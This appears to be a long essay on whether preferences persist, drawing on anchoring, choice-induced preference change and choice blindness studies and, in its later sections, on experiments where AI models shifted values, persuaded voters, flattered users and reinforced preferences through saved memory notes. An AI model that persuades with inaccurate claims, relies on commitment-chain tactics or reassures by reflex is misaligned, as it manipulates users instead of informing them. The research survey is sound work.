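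The order of the questions can have a similar effect. In an experiment with longer sounds, some of the 90 participants priced a 100-second sound first and worked up to 600 seconds, while others started at 600 and worked down. Those who started with the 600-second sound asked $5.16 for it, while those who ended with it asked $7.15 because they had already priced the shorter sounds and added to those prices. This is path dependence, because the valuation depends on the arbitrary order in which a person priced the sounds.

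Other people's judgments do not necessarily correct an arbitrary value. When Ariely and colleagues had small groups bid against each other in an auction, the bids within each group moved closer together, but the bids of groups first asked about 10 cents stayed far from those of groups first asked about $1. If Ruth and her friends had all read the same salary figure, she could learn little from their agreement about what independence is worth.

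Imprinting complicates the suggestion that Ruth shows she has learned something by applying her figure to new offers. Suppose an interviewer first asks whether she would give up €10,000 a year for more independence. She would accept any figure from €2,000 to €12,000, so she says yes. When she later compares two unfamiliar firms, or says what salary would make two jobs equally attractive, she will be consistent with that answer, even though the figure came from the interviewer.

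A comparison that doesn't involve money may be more revealing. After the pricing rounds with the longer sounds, participants ranked the sound against ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or finding the milk had gone off. The rankings did not depend on the number that had affected their prices. When the 44 students chose between the sound and having a finger squeezed in a vise, the two groups chose much the same way. The anchors seem to have changed the prices people asked without changing how much they disliked the sound, although a moderate effect could have gone undetected in such a small group. If Ruth's figure is high, an interviewer could therefore ask whether she would rather have more independence or three extra weeks of holiday.

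Values can be arbitrary even when no money is involved. Ariely and colleagues also asked 59 people to choose between drinking a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar and listening to the sound. People who had first considered one minute of the sound would put up with an average of 82 seconds of it to avoid the drink, compared with 162 seconds for those who had first considered three minutes.

### Two months later

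Each of these experiments took place in a single session. In *Uninformative Anchors Have Persistent Effects on Valuation Judgments* (2019), Yoon and Fong repeated the product experiment and asked people for their valuations again one to eight weeks later. They measured the anchor's effect as how many dollars valuations rose for each extra dollar in the random price.

| Study | People who finished | Effect right after the anchor | Later effect |
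|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 0.24 | 0.12 after four or eight weeks |
| 2 | 628 | 0.31 | 0.12 after one week |
| 3 | 362 | 0.33 | 0.14 after one week |

In Study 1, someone who had drawn a price of $80 would at first offer about $14 more for a product than someone who had drawn $20. About half of this difference disappeared within a week. Yoon and Fong randomly assigned people to return after four or eight weeks, when the difference was still about $7. The effect was no weaker in the eight-week group.

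The number affected people's prices even when they could not recall it. At the end of Study 1, 105 of the 146 participants who guessed the number were wrong, and the effect did not differ reliably between them and the others. The effect also appeared in people who had no earlier price to repeat. Half of the participants in Study 2 answered only the yes-or-no question on the first day, and when they named a price a week later, it depended on the anchor as much as in the group that had named one immediately.

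These results don't show whether the number or the decision about it had the lasting effect, because everyone who saw an anchor also had to accept or refuse it. The link with the anchor was, if anything, stronger among people whose later price contradicted their yes or no, which seems to count against imprinting. But people are most likely to contradict themselves when their value is close to the price they were offered, so selecting those people would produce a stronger link with or without imprinting.

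Yoon and Fong suggest that the question leads people to think of reasons a product might be worth the price, and that these reasons later come to mind more easily. Someone asked about paying $60 for a humidifier may remember how dry her bedroom is in winter. That is a real reason, and she may still have it two months later. But chance determined that she looked for reasons to pay $60 rather than $15, so we cannot say she weighed the relevant ones.

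### Whether anchors make people steadier

An anchor could stabilize a valuation as well as shift it. In Study 3, Yoon and Fong included a group that saw no anchor. Over the week, people who had seen a low anchor changed their valuations by about $4 less than this group, and people who had seen a middling one changed theirs by $2.60 less. The low-anchor valuations started $18 below the unanchored ones and were still $13 below at the end of the week. On a retest scored in dollars, people with low, arbitrary valuations would look more settled than people who had seen no anchor. In the earlier odds calculation, this would raise the survival rate of preferences that are not considered.

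But someone who values a kettle at $10 has less room to change her valuation in dollars than someone who values it at $40. It therefore matters whether proportional change fell too, but Yoon and Fong report the changes only in dollars. Across the two sessions, low-anchor valuations were on average about $16 lower than unanchored ones and changed by $4 less, a quarter of that difference. If unanchored valuations typically changed by exactly a quarter, so did low-anchor ones. If unanchored valuations changed by more than a quarter, low-anchor valuations were proportionally less stable than unanchored ones.

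The second case is more likely. Low-anchor valuations rose by about $5 relative to the unanchored ones during the week. If the unanchored average stayed level, the typical change in the low-anchor group was at least $5, because the average size of the changes cannot be smaller than the change in the average. The typical change in the unanchored group was then at least $9, which is more than a quarter of any average valuation below about $36. The products cost $39 on average in shops, and people often offer less than the shop price. The following table starts from an assumed unanchored valuation of $32 and an assumed typical change of $10, and its other rows follow from the reported differences.

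| Anchor | Average valuation | Typical change | Change as a share of the valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $32 | $10.00 | 31% |
| Low | $16 | $6.00 | 37% |
| Middling | $25 | $7.40 | 29% |
| High | $34 | $11.30 | 33% |

On these assumptions, a low anchor reduces how much valuations change in dollars but not in proportion, and a middling anchor reduces both slightly. Reanalyzing each person's proportional changes could show whether low anchors make valuations steadier. For now, the evidence that they leave people with lower valuations is much stronger.

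### Replications that found little or nothing

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing even the immediate effect. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the product experiment with anchors that students generated on a computer. Among the 79 students who named selling prices, the correlation between anchor and price ranged from −0.11 to 0.21 across products, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 in the original experiment. Among the 78 who named buying prices, the correlations were all close to zero. The same procedure had no effect on the price people asked for a lottery ticket.

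*The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) found an anchoring effect in three experiments, though it was smaller than in the original study. In the first experiment, the fifth of students with the highest anchors offered 1.3 to 1.9 times as much as the fifth with the lowest, compared with 2.2 to 3.5 times in the original. Neither the source of the anchor (a social security number or a deck of cards) nor the setting (a classroom or a laboratory) made a significant difference. Combining 30 product-level results from five studies, Yoon and colleagues estimate an average correlation of 0.27 between the anchor and the amount offered.

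The effect was stronger when the anchors covered the range of prices that people found plausible. Hardly anyone would pay $25 for a box of chocolates, let alone $75, so it makes little difference which of the two they consider first. The products in Fudenberg and colleagues' experiment had the least overlap between anchors and plausible prices, which may explain part of their null result, though Yoon and colleagues doubt that it explains everything.

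*On the effect of anchoring on valuations* (Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof, 2019) proposes that anchors affect valuations only when people think they are informative. In its experiment, 316 people each rolled a ten-sided die twice to produce a price below €10, said whether they would sell a bottle of wine for that price, and then named the lowest price they would accept. The anchor was obviously random, and it had no detectable effect. Valuations rose by 2 cents for each euro in the anchor, with a confidence interval from −10 to 14 cents. The interval excludes immediate effects as large as the 24 to 33 cents per dollar in Yoon and Fong's studies.

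Ioannidis and colleagues also reviewed earlier experiments with real payments. They found an effect when people could have thought the anchor was informative, but none when it was plainly random. They put Yoon and Fong's studies in the first category because the instructions did not rule out a connection between the random price and the product's real price. This interpretation is reasonable, but all the results with plainly random anchors came from two papers, theirs and one by Fudenberg and colleagues. It also fits poorly with the finding that a price drawn from a deck of cards was as effective an anchor as a social security number, although that comparison included only 116 students.

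If Ioannidis and colleagues are right, people adopt an arbitrary valuation because they mistake a random number for information, and they may abandon it once they learn where the number came from. Researchers could test this by telling participants the number's source before a retest. The distinction may matter less in everyday life, because most numbers that people see before a decision look informative, including the predictions that some AI systems display.

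These replications cast doubt on how often an anchor has an effect, but none of them retested people days or weeks later, so they provide no evidence about how long the effect lasts.

### Liking what one is about to choose

Choosing can affect preferences even without a misleading number. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2007) asked 28 students to rate features of jobs, such as working in a cubicle, from −5 to 5. The students then chose between two invented job offers. One had a higher salary and more holiday, but a 35-minute commute and a cubicle. The other had a private office and an 18-minute commute, but lower pay and little holiday. They rated the features again after choosing and once more a week later.

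The students' ratings shifted to support their choice. Those who took the better-paid job now found the cubicle less unpleasant and the private office less attractive. An index of how strongly the ratings favoured the chosen job rose from an average of 0.41 before the students saw the offers to 0.95 when they chose, then fell to 0.10 a week later. In a second experiment with 82 students, the shift faded within 15 minutes. Earlier studies by the same group indicate that most of the shift happens before the decision, as people begin to favour one option, so it seems to be part of how they decide rather than an excuse they make afterwards.

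Simon and colleagues conclude that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand, and that these preferences do not constrain later decisions. However, some of the shift in students' importance ratings may have lasted a week, though 28 students are too few to tell. Before seeing the offers, students gave equal importance to the features on which their eventual choice was strong and those on which it was weak. They rated the strong features 1.3 points higher than the weak ones when they chose, and 0.4 points higher a week later.

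Before the last ratings, the students also read that both companies had moved to another state, so they no longer had a decision to stick to. The experimenters did not ask them to choose again. Ruth's two offers are still open after a month, so she has more reason to keep viewing B favourably.

In *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?* (2012), Tali Sharot and colleagues found that making a choice can change people's preferences for years. People rated holiday destinations, made hypothetical choices between them and rated them again. Two and a half to three years later, they still rated the destinations they had chosen higher than they had at first.

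### A preference that was there all along

Results like this need careful checking because of a statistical artefact that Keith Chen and Jane Risen described in 2010. In the usual design, people rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected item's rating tends to fall, but this would happen even if nobody's preferences had changed.

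Suppose many people rate both Greece and Norway 6 as holiday destinations. Because ratings contain error, half of these people have true scores of 6.5 for Greece and 5.5 for Norway, and the other half have the reverse. If people choose the place they truly prefer 80% of the time, the chosen place's true score will be 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 points higher than the rejected place's on average. This gap will appear when people rate the places again after choosing, even though their preferences haven't changed, because their choices reveal a difference that the first ratings missed.

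If the true scores stayed the same, a third rating three years later would show the same 0.6 points, so the artefact looks exactly like a lasting change. It cannot explain why the shift in Simon and colleagues' experiments went away, but it is a serious rival explanation for any shift that persists.

Researchers can measure the artefact by having a control group rate the items twice before choosing. The choice cannot have affected that group's second rating, so any gap between the chosen and rejected items must come from the artefact. Chen and Risen found such a gap. When people follow the usual order of rating, choosing and rating again, only the part of the effect that exceeds this gap can be due to choosing.

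Another solution is to make the choice blind, so that it reveals nothing about what a person already preferred. In a 2010 experiment by Sharot, Cristina Velasquez and Raymond Dolan, people believed they were choosing between two hidden holiday destinations and learned only afterwards which one they had picked. They still raised their ratings of the destinations they had picked, but not of those a computer had picked for them. A 2021 meta-analysis by Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, limited to designs that avoid the artefact, also concluded that choosing changes preferences.

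Sharot and colleagues report that existing preferences could not account for the shift that lasted more than two years, and that it occurred only when people had made the choices themselves. This is the best evidence that a choice can have a permanent effect. However, the study used imaginary holidays, and people who take a real one also find out whether they like the place.

### Defending a choice one never made

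Choice blindness experiments separate the effect of a choice from the preference behind it. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues show people pairs of faces, ask which is more attractive and then secretly swap the two, so that people seem to have chosen the face they rejected. Many don't notice, and when asked to explain their choice, they give reasons for preferring the face they rejected.

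In a 2014 study, Johansson and colleagues had people choose between the same faces again. After an unnoticed swap, people became more likely to choose the face they had originally rejected, and they rated it more highly. The artefact that Chen and Risen described would have had the opposite effect, because the original choice was a sign that people preferred the other face.

In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues (2018) asked people questions on political issues, secretly moved some of their answers to the opposite side, and showed the answers back to them. In the first experiment, 140 participants corrected only about half of the altered answers. Some participants just confirmed the answers, while others also gave arguments for them. When they rated the issues again a week later, both groups had moved towards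 the altered answers, and the shift was considerably larger among those who had given arguments. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same results.

People may be most likely to miss an alteration when they had no firm view, so these shifts do not mean that settled convictions are easy to reverse. The comparison between the two groups is still worrying, because giving reasons usually distinguishes a considered preference from an improvised one. Here, people argued for a position they had never taken, and their arguments helped make it last.

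If an interviewer mistakenly notes that Ruth chose job A and asks her why, she might mention the salary, find her own answer convincing and choose A in the retest. Even when the notes are right, asking for reasons could strengthen a choice she had little reason to make. An interviewer who wants to know whether Ruth's preference has lasted should therefore ask her to choose again before discussing her reasons.

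### When the shifts fade and when they last

Nobody has established a general rule for how long such shifts last. Yoon and Fong review experiments on the influence of other people's opinions. That influence lasted four months in one study and no more than three days in another, but the experiments differ in too many ways for directly comparing these durations to mean much.

Whether a shift lasts may depend on whether it concerns a general feature or a particular thing. In Simon and colleagues' experiments, shifts in how students rated general features of jobs had faded when the students rated them again after the decision. The shifts that lasted concerned particular things, such as a keyboard, a holiday destination or a political proposal, which people were asked about again. People may adjust their view of commuting to get through one decision and then return to their usual view, but keep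 a changed valuation of the specific thing they chose or priced.

Part of an anchor's effect may fade for a different reason. Some psychologists think a number can distort how people use a scale without changing how they see the product, so $30 sounds cheap just after someone has mentioned $80. That distortion should disappear once people no longer have the number in mind, which would fit the early loss of about half the effect. The remaining half would then be a real change in what people think the product is worth to them.

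If Ruth's preferences behave the same way, her views on salary and commuting may return to what they were before her evening with the assistant, while she goes on choosing B. Retesting only her choice would miss this. An interviewer could ask her to rate the features of both jobs and say how much each matters to her before asking which job she would take. If A now comes out ahead on her own ratings and she still picks B, either the ratings leave out something she cares about or she has kept her choice after losing her reasons for it.

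## What lasts after a conversation with an AI

Researchers have only recently begun to check whether the effects of talking to an AI last. In one experiment, a shift in people's values disappeared within minutes. In another, more than a third of the effect of persuasive conversations remained after a month. Neither result shows whether people had good reasons for changing their views.

### A shift in values that faded within minutes

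An assistant can change which values people put first without recommending anything. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice on three dilemmas that people had posted online. One poster had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying in the city their partner liked. Another was an 18-year-old who wanted to become a personal trainer, while his stepfather wanted him to study law. After each dilemma, participants read short portraits of people with different values and rated from 1 to 6 how much they resembled each one.

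Participants had no AI for the first and third dilemmas. Before writing about the second, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, usually for less than ten minutes. The researchers instructed each model to act as a thinking partner and not to recommend an action or argue for any value. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

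The main outcome was *personal focus*, which is the importance a person gives to her own interests, such as achievement and independence, minus the importance she gives to social values, such as tradition and concern for others. The effect of a conversation is then

effect = change in personal focus with a conversation − change with the fixed text

where both changes start from the first dilemma. Right after the second dilemma, the effect was 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini, or between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations. People mainly gave more weight to personal success. They did not report caring much less about others.

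After the third dilemma, the effects ranged from −0.06 to 0.08, and none was statistically significant. That part of the session took only about six minutes, so most of the shift probably faded quickly. Some of it could have gone undetected, because the reported p-values imply a margin of error of about 0.26 points on each estimate, and a third of the original effect would be only 0.10 to 0.14 points. The people who had talked to an AI also did not return fully to where they had started. About a third of the narrowing between the groups came from the comparison group drifting towards personal focus too.

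Because each dilemma was new, the study shows what happened to people's general priorities, not to their views of the cases they had discussed. Someone who had talked about the job in another city might still have given the same advice about it a month later. The conversations did influence participants' advice, which shared more words with their own conversation than with another participant's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. The results would therefore fit earlier evidence that shifts in general priorities fade sooner than changed views of particular things.

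It is also unclear whether the models caused the shift or only gave people more time to think. Participants who had a conversation spent about four minutes longer on the second dilemma than those who read the text. A comparison group that spent the extra minutes writing down their own thoughts would help separate these two explanations.

Even a ten-minute shift in values can matter if a person makes a decision during it. Suppose the conversation briefly makes independence seem more important to Ruth, and she accepts job B before going to bed. Her values may return to normal by morning, but she has still accepted the job, and having chosen it may make her like it more. An interviewer who calls a month later would find a stable preference for B and no sign of the shift that led to it. Rahman and colleagues suggest asking about people's values before the conversation, or again after a delay,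 to avoid mistaking a passing emphasis for a lasting priority.

Values do not always return to normal so quickly. Rahman and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Sharon Arieli, Adam Grant and Lilach Sagiv, in which a 30-minute exercise meant to make people care more about others still had a measurable effect four weeks later. Unlike the thinking partners, which did not name any value, that exercise deliberately targeted one.

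### Career plans after four days of reflection

Serena Soh and colleagues followed people for longer in a randomized trial of career reflection. On four days, young adults chose a career goal, picked an obstacle and a strategy for overcoming it, planned three steps and imagined their future selves. Half did this in conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and half answered nearly the same questions on a form. The researchers ran the trial first with 165 students and then with a national sample of 277 people, of whom 224 completed it. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) summarizes the results and analyses all 17,930 messages from the conversations.

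In the larger sample, people who had talked to the AI finished the programme slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful than those who had used the form (standardized effects between 0.04 and 0.08). A month later, the AI group was exploring a wider range of careers (effect of 0.13).

The questionnaires behind these outcomes measured how committed people felt, how much they doubted their plans and how actively they were exploring others, but not which career they preferred. Someone who wanted to be a nurse at the end of the programme and a lawyer a month later could get the same commitment score both times, and someone who wanted to be a nurse throughout could become more doubtful. The trial therefore does not show whether people's preferences lasted.

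More doubt isn't necessarily bad, since a person who discovers that she has more options than she thought should probably be less sure of her first choice for a while. But the AI seldom gave participants a reason for doubt. Although its instructions for the larger sample called for "gently challenging" questions, it raised a doubt or counterpoint in only 1.2% of its messages, and more than half of the participants never received one. It praised or reassured them in 52% of its messages, whether they were exploring options, describing an obstacle or changing their plans.

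Asking people to decide was the only AI behaviour that Nepal and colleagues could link to doubt. The AI did this about ten times per participant. Participants did not choose in 15% of their answers, for instance because they wanted to combine two options. The AI nearly always asked again, and just over half of these exchanges then ended in a commitment. The certainty of those commitments was 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 5 in human-validated ratings, compared with 4.3 for other commitments. One participant wrote afterwards, "For this study I had to choose one direction."

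Participants who received more of these requests reported more doubt at the end of the programme, even after the researchers adjusted for their initial doubt (a standardized effect of 0.25). This was the only one of 32 such associations that remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The direction of cause is uncertain because the AI repeated its question when people hesitated, so indecisive people would have received more requests anyway. No feature of the conversations predicted how people felt about their plans a month later, though that analysis included only 89 people.

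These results complicate the worry that an early decision fixes later ones. If Ruth says B only because the assistant has asked her twice, she may hold that answer more loosely than one she volunteers. She may still repeat it a month later, which the trial can't rule out because it measured doubt rather than choices. A developer who judged the AI by people's closing messages would also have wrongly concluded that it was settling their plans. The average certainty rating rose from 4.11 in the first message of a session to 4.32 in the last, yet the AI group ended the programme less committed than the group that had used the form.

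*AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) compared an AI chatbot with a written questionnaire and with no support. Goal commitment did not differ significantly between the three groups, either at first or at the later follow-up. Compared with written reflection, the chatbot mainly added a sense of accountability. Feeling accountable to a chatbot may help someone carry out a plan, but it is not a reason to want the goal. If that feeling kept them attached to the goal, the result would be entrenchment.

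In *AI-Guided Value Clarification and Wise Reasoning*, Wen and Ma (2026) tested an AI-guided exercise with 111 Chinese university students and report that it improved the clarity of their values and their sense of authenticity and agency. But people can feel clear about their values without holding them steadily, just as Hoeffler and Ariely's students could be surer of their choices without being more consistent.

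### Persuasive conversations a month later

Studies of persuasion come closer to a retest, because researchers ask participants about the same view before the conversation, after it and sometimes again weeks later. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 participants in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, and an AI then tried to move them towards a given position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

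In the first experiment, the researchers contacted people again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o and found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. GPT-4o had moved people 2.9 points (41%) more in conversation than with a 200-word written message. This implies that the immediate effect of conversation was about 10 points, of which roughly 4 would have remained after a month.

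*Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, a 2025 study by Lin and colleagues, found smaller shifts in views of presidential candidates, which people hold more firmly. The AI argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 American election. According to a referee's report on the manuscript, the conversations moved people by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later, which would be a point or less. Another referee asked how many participants had dropped out by then. Dropout matters because people who enjoyed the conversation may have been both easier to persuade and more willing to come back.

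Changes in moral judgments can also last. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which a chatbot instructed to shift people's moral judgments did so in five minutes, and the change lasted two weeks. Conversations on an unrelated subject did not change people's judgments.

An AI can also change how firmly people hold a view. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes an experiment in which 1,968 people either talked to GPT-4 about issues such as housing and immigration or had a non-political conversation. The researchers told the AI either to strengthen or to weaken participants' views. The political conversations lowered people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, and the researchers found no evidence that the AI could raise it.

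A retest that records only which side a person takes would miss this change. Someone who opposes a housing plan both before the conversation and three weeks later has a stable answer, even if she is now much less sure of it. Her next answer may differ, since Koriat found that people were less likely to repeat choices they had made with low confidence.

Assistants may still be able to make people surer of themselves. People who already feel certain about immigration have little room to become more certain, and Nepal and colleagues cite laboratory experiments by Myra Cheng and colleagues in which flattering AI responses made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. Ruth's assistant would be more likely to influence her by agreeing with her than by arguing about housing policy.

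### Changing what people do without changing what they say

Even if Ruth tells an interviewer twice that she prefers B, a study of petitions gives some reason for caution about expecting her to take it. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people. AI models tried to persuade people in the United Kingdom to sign real petitions, on subjects such as animal welfare and child poverty, with their own names and email addresses. The experiments compared these conversations with conversations about a neutral topic.

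The persuasive conversations raised the share of participants who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the second experiment, average support for the petitions rose by only 0.15 standard deviations. The correlation between how much a version of the conversation changed attitudes and how many signatures it produced was 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight in the second.

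These correlations are very imprecise because there are so few versions to compare. A standard calculation gives 95% intervals of about −0.47 to 0.55 for the first and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second, so a strong relationship is still possible. The results for individual strategies are more informative. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes but the least effective of the eight ways to get them to sign. It raised the share who signed by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that could combine all the others.

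The conversations changed attitudes mostly among people who had not supported the petition, but increased signing mostly among people who already supported it. A supporter could therefore rate the petition the same before and after the conversation and still sign it because of what the AI said. Researchers who asked only for her opinion would miss this effect.

Some strategies worked without offering any reason to support the petition. In one, the AI led people through a series of small commitments, starting with values they shared and ending with a pledge, so that signing seemed consistent. This raised signing by 20.6 points. It relies on people's wish to be consistent, which is a cause of entrenchment. In another, the AI helped people plan exactly when and how they would act, which raised signing by 21.2 points. Such planning could help a person act on a considered preference that she had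 neglected.

What a person says may still predict what she will do, because Hackenburg and colleagues compared the average effects of different conversations and did not measure how well each person's opinion predicted her own behaviour. They also measured everything in one session, so they did not ask the signers a month later whether they were still glad they had signed. Signing a petition also takes much less commitment than taking a new job. An interviewer would need to record both what Ruth says she prefers and what she does, because either could change while the other stayed the same.

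### Similar remainders from different causes

The 36% to 42% of the change that remained in the 2025 persuasion study is not necessarily the part that people had thought through, because random prices kept a similar share of their effect on valuations. The weekend of discussion in Dallas also seemed to keep a similar share of its effect, until the researchers accounted for changes in the control group.

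These shares come from different questions and different delays, so they don't show that all influences fade at the same rate. Still, an average of around 40% of a change could remain after people see a random number or a one-sided argument, so that much persistence doesn't show that they had good reasons to keep the change.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI models were most persuasive when they gave many facts and pieces of evidence. Telling the models to provide information increased the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, and each additional checkable claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points. This might suggest that people were persuaded by good reasons, since they seem to have responded to the content of the arguments and not merely to a friendly tone.

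However, the methods that made the AI more persuasive also made its claims less accurate. One person may keep her new view because she learned a true fact, and another because nobody has corrected a false statistic. Both add to the average change that remains after a month. Even if every claim were true, the AI's task was to argue for one position, so participants might hear ten good reasons for a policy and none against it. A considered preference has to survive hearing the reasons against it too.

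The researchers already have some of the data needed to study this. They checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims across the experiments. Among the people they contacted again, they could compare how much of the shift remained after conversations with mostly accurate claims and after conversations with many false ones. If just as much remained after the conversations with many false claims, that would suggest that people had not used the month to test what they had heard. The comparison could not be conclusive, because the AI may have made more false claims on some issues than on others.

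A change of view that fades is equally hard to interpret. A person may return to her old view because she has forgotten a good argument that she would have wanted to remember. Or she may have discussed the argument with a friend and heard a good reply, in which case she has weighed the question more thoroughly than she did during the conversation.

### What an average leaves out

When the average remainder is 40%, individual people may also have kept more or less than 40% of the change. Suppose a conversation moves everyone by 10 points, and the average shift a month later is 4 points. Suppose also that people's answers would vary over the month anyway, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The table below shows three ways to reach the same average.

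| What happens during the month | Average shift left | Standard deviation of people's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone slides back from 10 points to 4 | 4 points | 20.0 |
| 40% keep all 10 points and 60% return to their old view | 4 points | 20.6 |
| 70% keep all 10 points and 30% end up 10 points beyond their old view in the other direction | 4 points | 22.0 |

In the first case, the conversation has a weak lasting effect on everybody, while in the second it has no lasting effect on most people and a full one on the rest. That difference would matter a great deal to someone worried about assistants planting views, but it barely affects how much people's changes vary. If the changes are normally distributed, researchers would need about 9,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of telling a standard deviation of 20.6 from one of 20.0.

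Where people start on the scale matters too. A referee for the voter study pointed out that moving a committed supporter from 100 to 98 means little, and asked how many participants had crossed the midpoint to favour the other candidate. An average shift of 2 points could come from everyone moving slightly or from a few people changing sides.

An average near zero can likewise hide lasting changes in opposite directions. In Rahman and colleagues' study, some participants could have stayed more focused on themselves after the third dilemma while others had become less so. That would normally have made people's values more varied, but the differences between participants' value profiles after the third dilemma had shrunk by 8% to 22% in the three groups that had talked to an AI. In the comparison group, they had grown by 12%.

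This narrowing is a possible after-effect that did not show up in the average. People differed less in how strongly they put some values ahead of others, though they had not come to agree on which values matter most. The narrowing was statistically significant for ChatGPT and Gemini but not for Claude. Part of the contrast comes from the comparison group becoming more varied, so the result would be worth replicating before anyone relies on it heavily.

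### A missing test of consolidation

None of these studies directly tested whether stability after AI-assisted reflection is consolidation. The persuasion experiments measured the same view again, but the AI had argued for one side. The AI thinking partners didn't argue for a side, but their study ended within an hour and didn't return to the dilemma people had discussed. The career trial combined reflection with a follow-up after a month, but the follow-up measured how settled people felt rather than what they had decided.

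The researchers could run a closer test using their existing records of the career goals that participants in both groups named in the first activity. They could ask the same people what their goal is now, what the reasons against it are, and what would make them give it up. If the AI helped people consolidate their preferences, AI users who kept their goals should answer the last two questions better than people who used the form. A higher rate of unchanged goals among AI users would not by itself show that the AI had helped in this way.

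The transcripts could also help to explain why some goals lasted. In 45% of the messages in which the AI asked for a decision, it also praised or reassured the person, often endorsing an option while asking her to choose it. If people were more likely to keep a goal the AI had praised than one they had chosen without such encouragement, even when they had sounded equally certain about both, that would suggest entrenchment. However, the AI might have praised the goals that suited people best. To rule that out, researchers would have to randomize which goals the AI praised.

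## How continued use of an assistant can lock a preference in

The AI conversations described so far ended within minutes or days, but many people use the same assistant for months. Some assistants also save notes about their users and draw on them later. A saved answer can then influence a person's later answers long after they have forgotten giving it. *Lock-in* is entrenchment maintained by a system that stores a person's earlier answers and feeds them back.

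Suppose that after Ruth's evening with the assistant, it saves the note "Ruth prefers small firms". A week later she asks what to ask the two employers, and the assistant suggests asking the small firm about her future role and the large one about its hierarchy. When she asks for a summary of her thinking, the summary begins with her preference for B. She reads it on the morning of the retest and says B, and the assistant may save that answer as further support for its note. Her second answer is no longer independent of her first, even though the assistant never lied to her or urged her to take B.

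### Copying and averaging

A small model shows what this does to a retest. As in the measurement model used earlier, Ruth's first answer, a rating of how much she favours B, is the sum of an underlying preference T and an error e₁:

X₁ = T + e₁

Her second answer gives weight w to the remembered first answer and the rest to a fresh judgment with a new error:

X₂ = w · X₁ + (1 − w) · (T + e₂) = T + w · e₁ + (1 − w) · e₂

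If underlying preferences and errors each have a variance of 1 across people, then

retest correlation = (1 + w) / √(2 × [1 + w² + (1 − w)²])

correlation of the second answer with T = 1 / √(1 + w² + (1 − w)²)

The last column of the table is for people who have no underlying preference, so that their answers contain only error.

| Weight on the first answer (w) | Retest correlation | Second answer's correlation with T | Retest correlation if there is no T |
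|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.97 |

Remembering her first answer makes Ruth's second a little more accurate, because an average of two judgments with separate errors is more accurate than either alone. The benefit is greatest when both judgments count equally. If she gives the first answer more weight than that, accuracy falls, and if she simply copies it, accuracy is back at 0.71. The retest correlation keeps rising, though, because both answers now contain the first error. Weights of 0.2 and 0.8 on the first answer produce equally accurate second answers, but the retest correlations are 0.65 and 0.98 respectively.

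Without an assistant, the retest correlation would be 0.50 for people with an underlying preference and 0 for people without one, so a researcher could easily tell the two groups apart. When the second answer gives a weight of 0.8 to the stored first one, the correlations are 0.98 and 0.97. A third interview would not help much. If every later answer gives the stored first one the same weight, the three-interview method would estimate reliability at 0.98, even though half of the variation in the first answers is error.

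The long-run effect depends on what the assistant stores. If it keeps the first answer for good, the correlation between later answers and T never exceeds 0.77. If it replaces the note after each conversation, the first error gradually fades. With a weight of 0.8, the correlation then reaches 0.89 by the fifth answer and 0.94 by the tenth. This improvement requires Ruth to form a fresh judgment every time. If each summary slants her thinking in the same direction, the new errors resemble the old ones and do not average out.

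### Ratings that follow predictions

Film and shopping sites have had a loop like this for decades. A user rates some items, the site predicts her ratings of others, and it bases new predictions on her later ratings, which she often gives with the prediction in view. *Is seeing believing?* (Cosley and colleagues, 2003) found that users tended to rate towards the displayed prediction whether or not it was accurate. Sami's lecture slides, *Explanations and Interface Variations* (2009), add that when users of the film site MovieLens rated films again, about 60% of their ratings were consistent with the earlier ones, and consistency rose when the site displayed an accurate "prediction".

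In other cases, the displayed figure was one point above or below the user's original rating, and users tended to shift their new rating in the same direction. The accurate prediction was therefore presumably the user's own earlier rating, which would make this a direct example of a system raising consistency by showing people their old answers. But Cosley and colleagues also found that users could detect systems that manipulated predictions.

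Those users were recalling films they had seen before. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, tested whether predictions also influence ratings of something people have just experienced. In their first experiment, 206 people watched an episode of a comedy they did not know. Some first read that a recommender system expected them to rate it 4.5 out of 5, and they gave it 3.48 on average. Others read 1.5 and gave it 2.78. The gap was similar when people saw the prediction after the episode, so the prediction probably influenced their ratings rather than their experience of watching. When the researchers described the system as an early version making tentative predictions, the gap shrank to 0.25 points and was no longer statistically significant.

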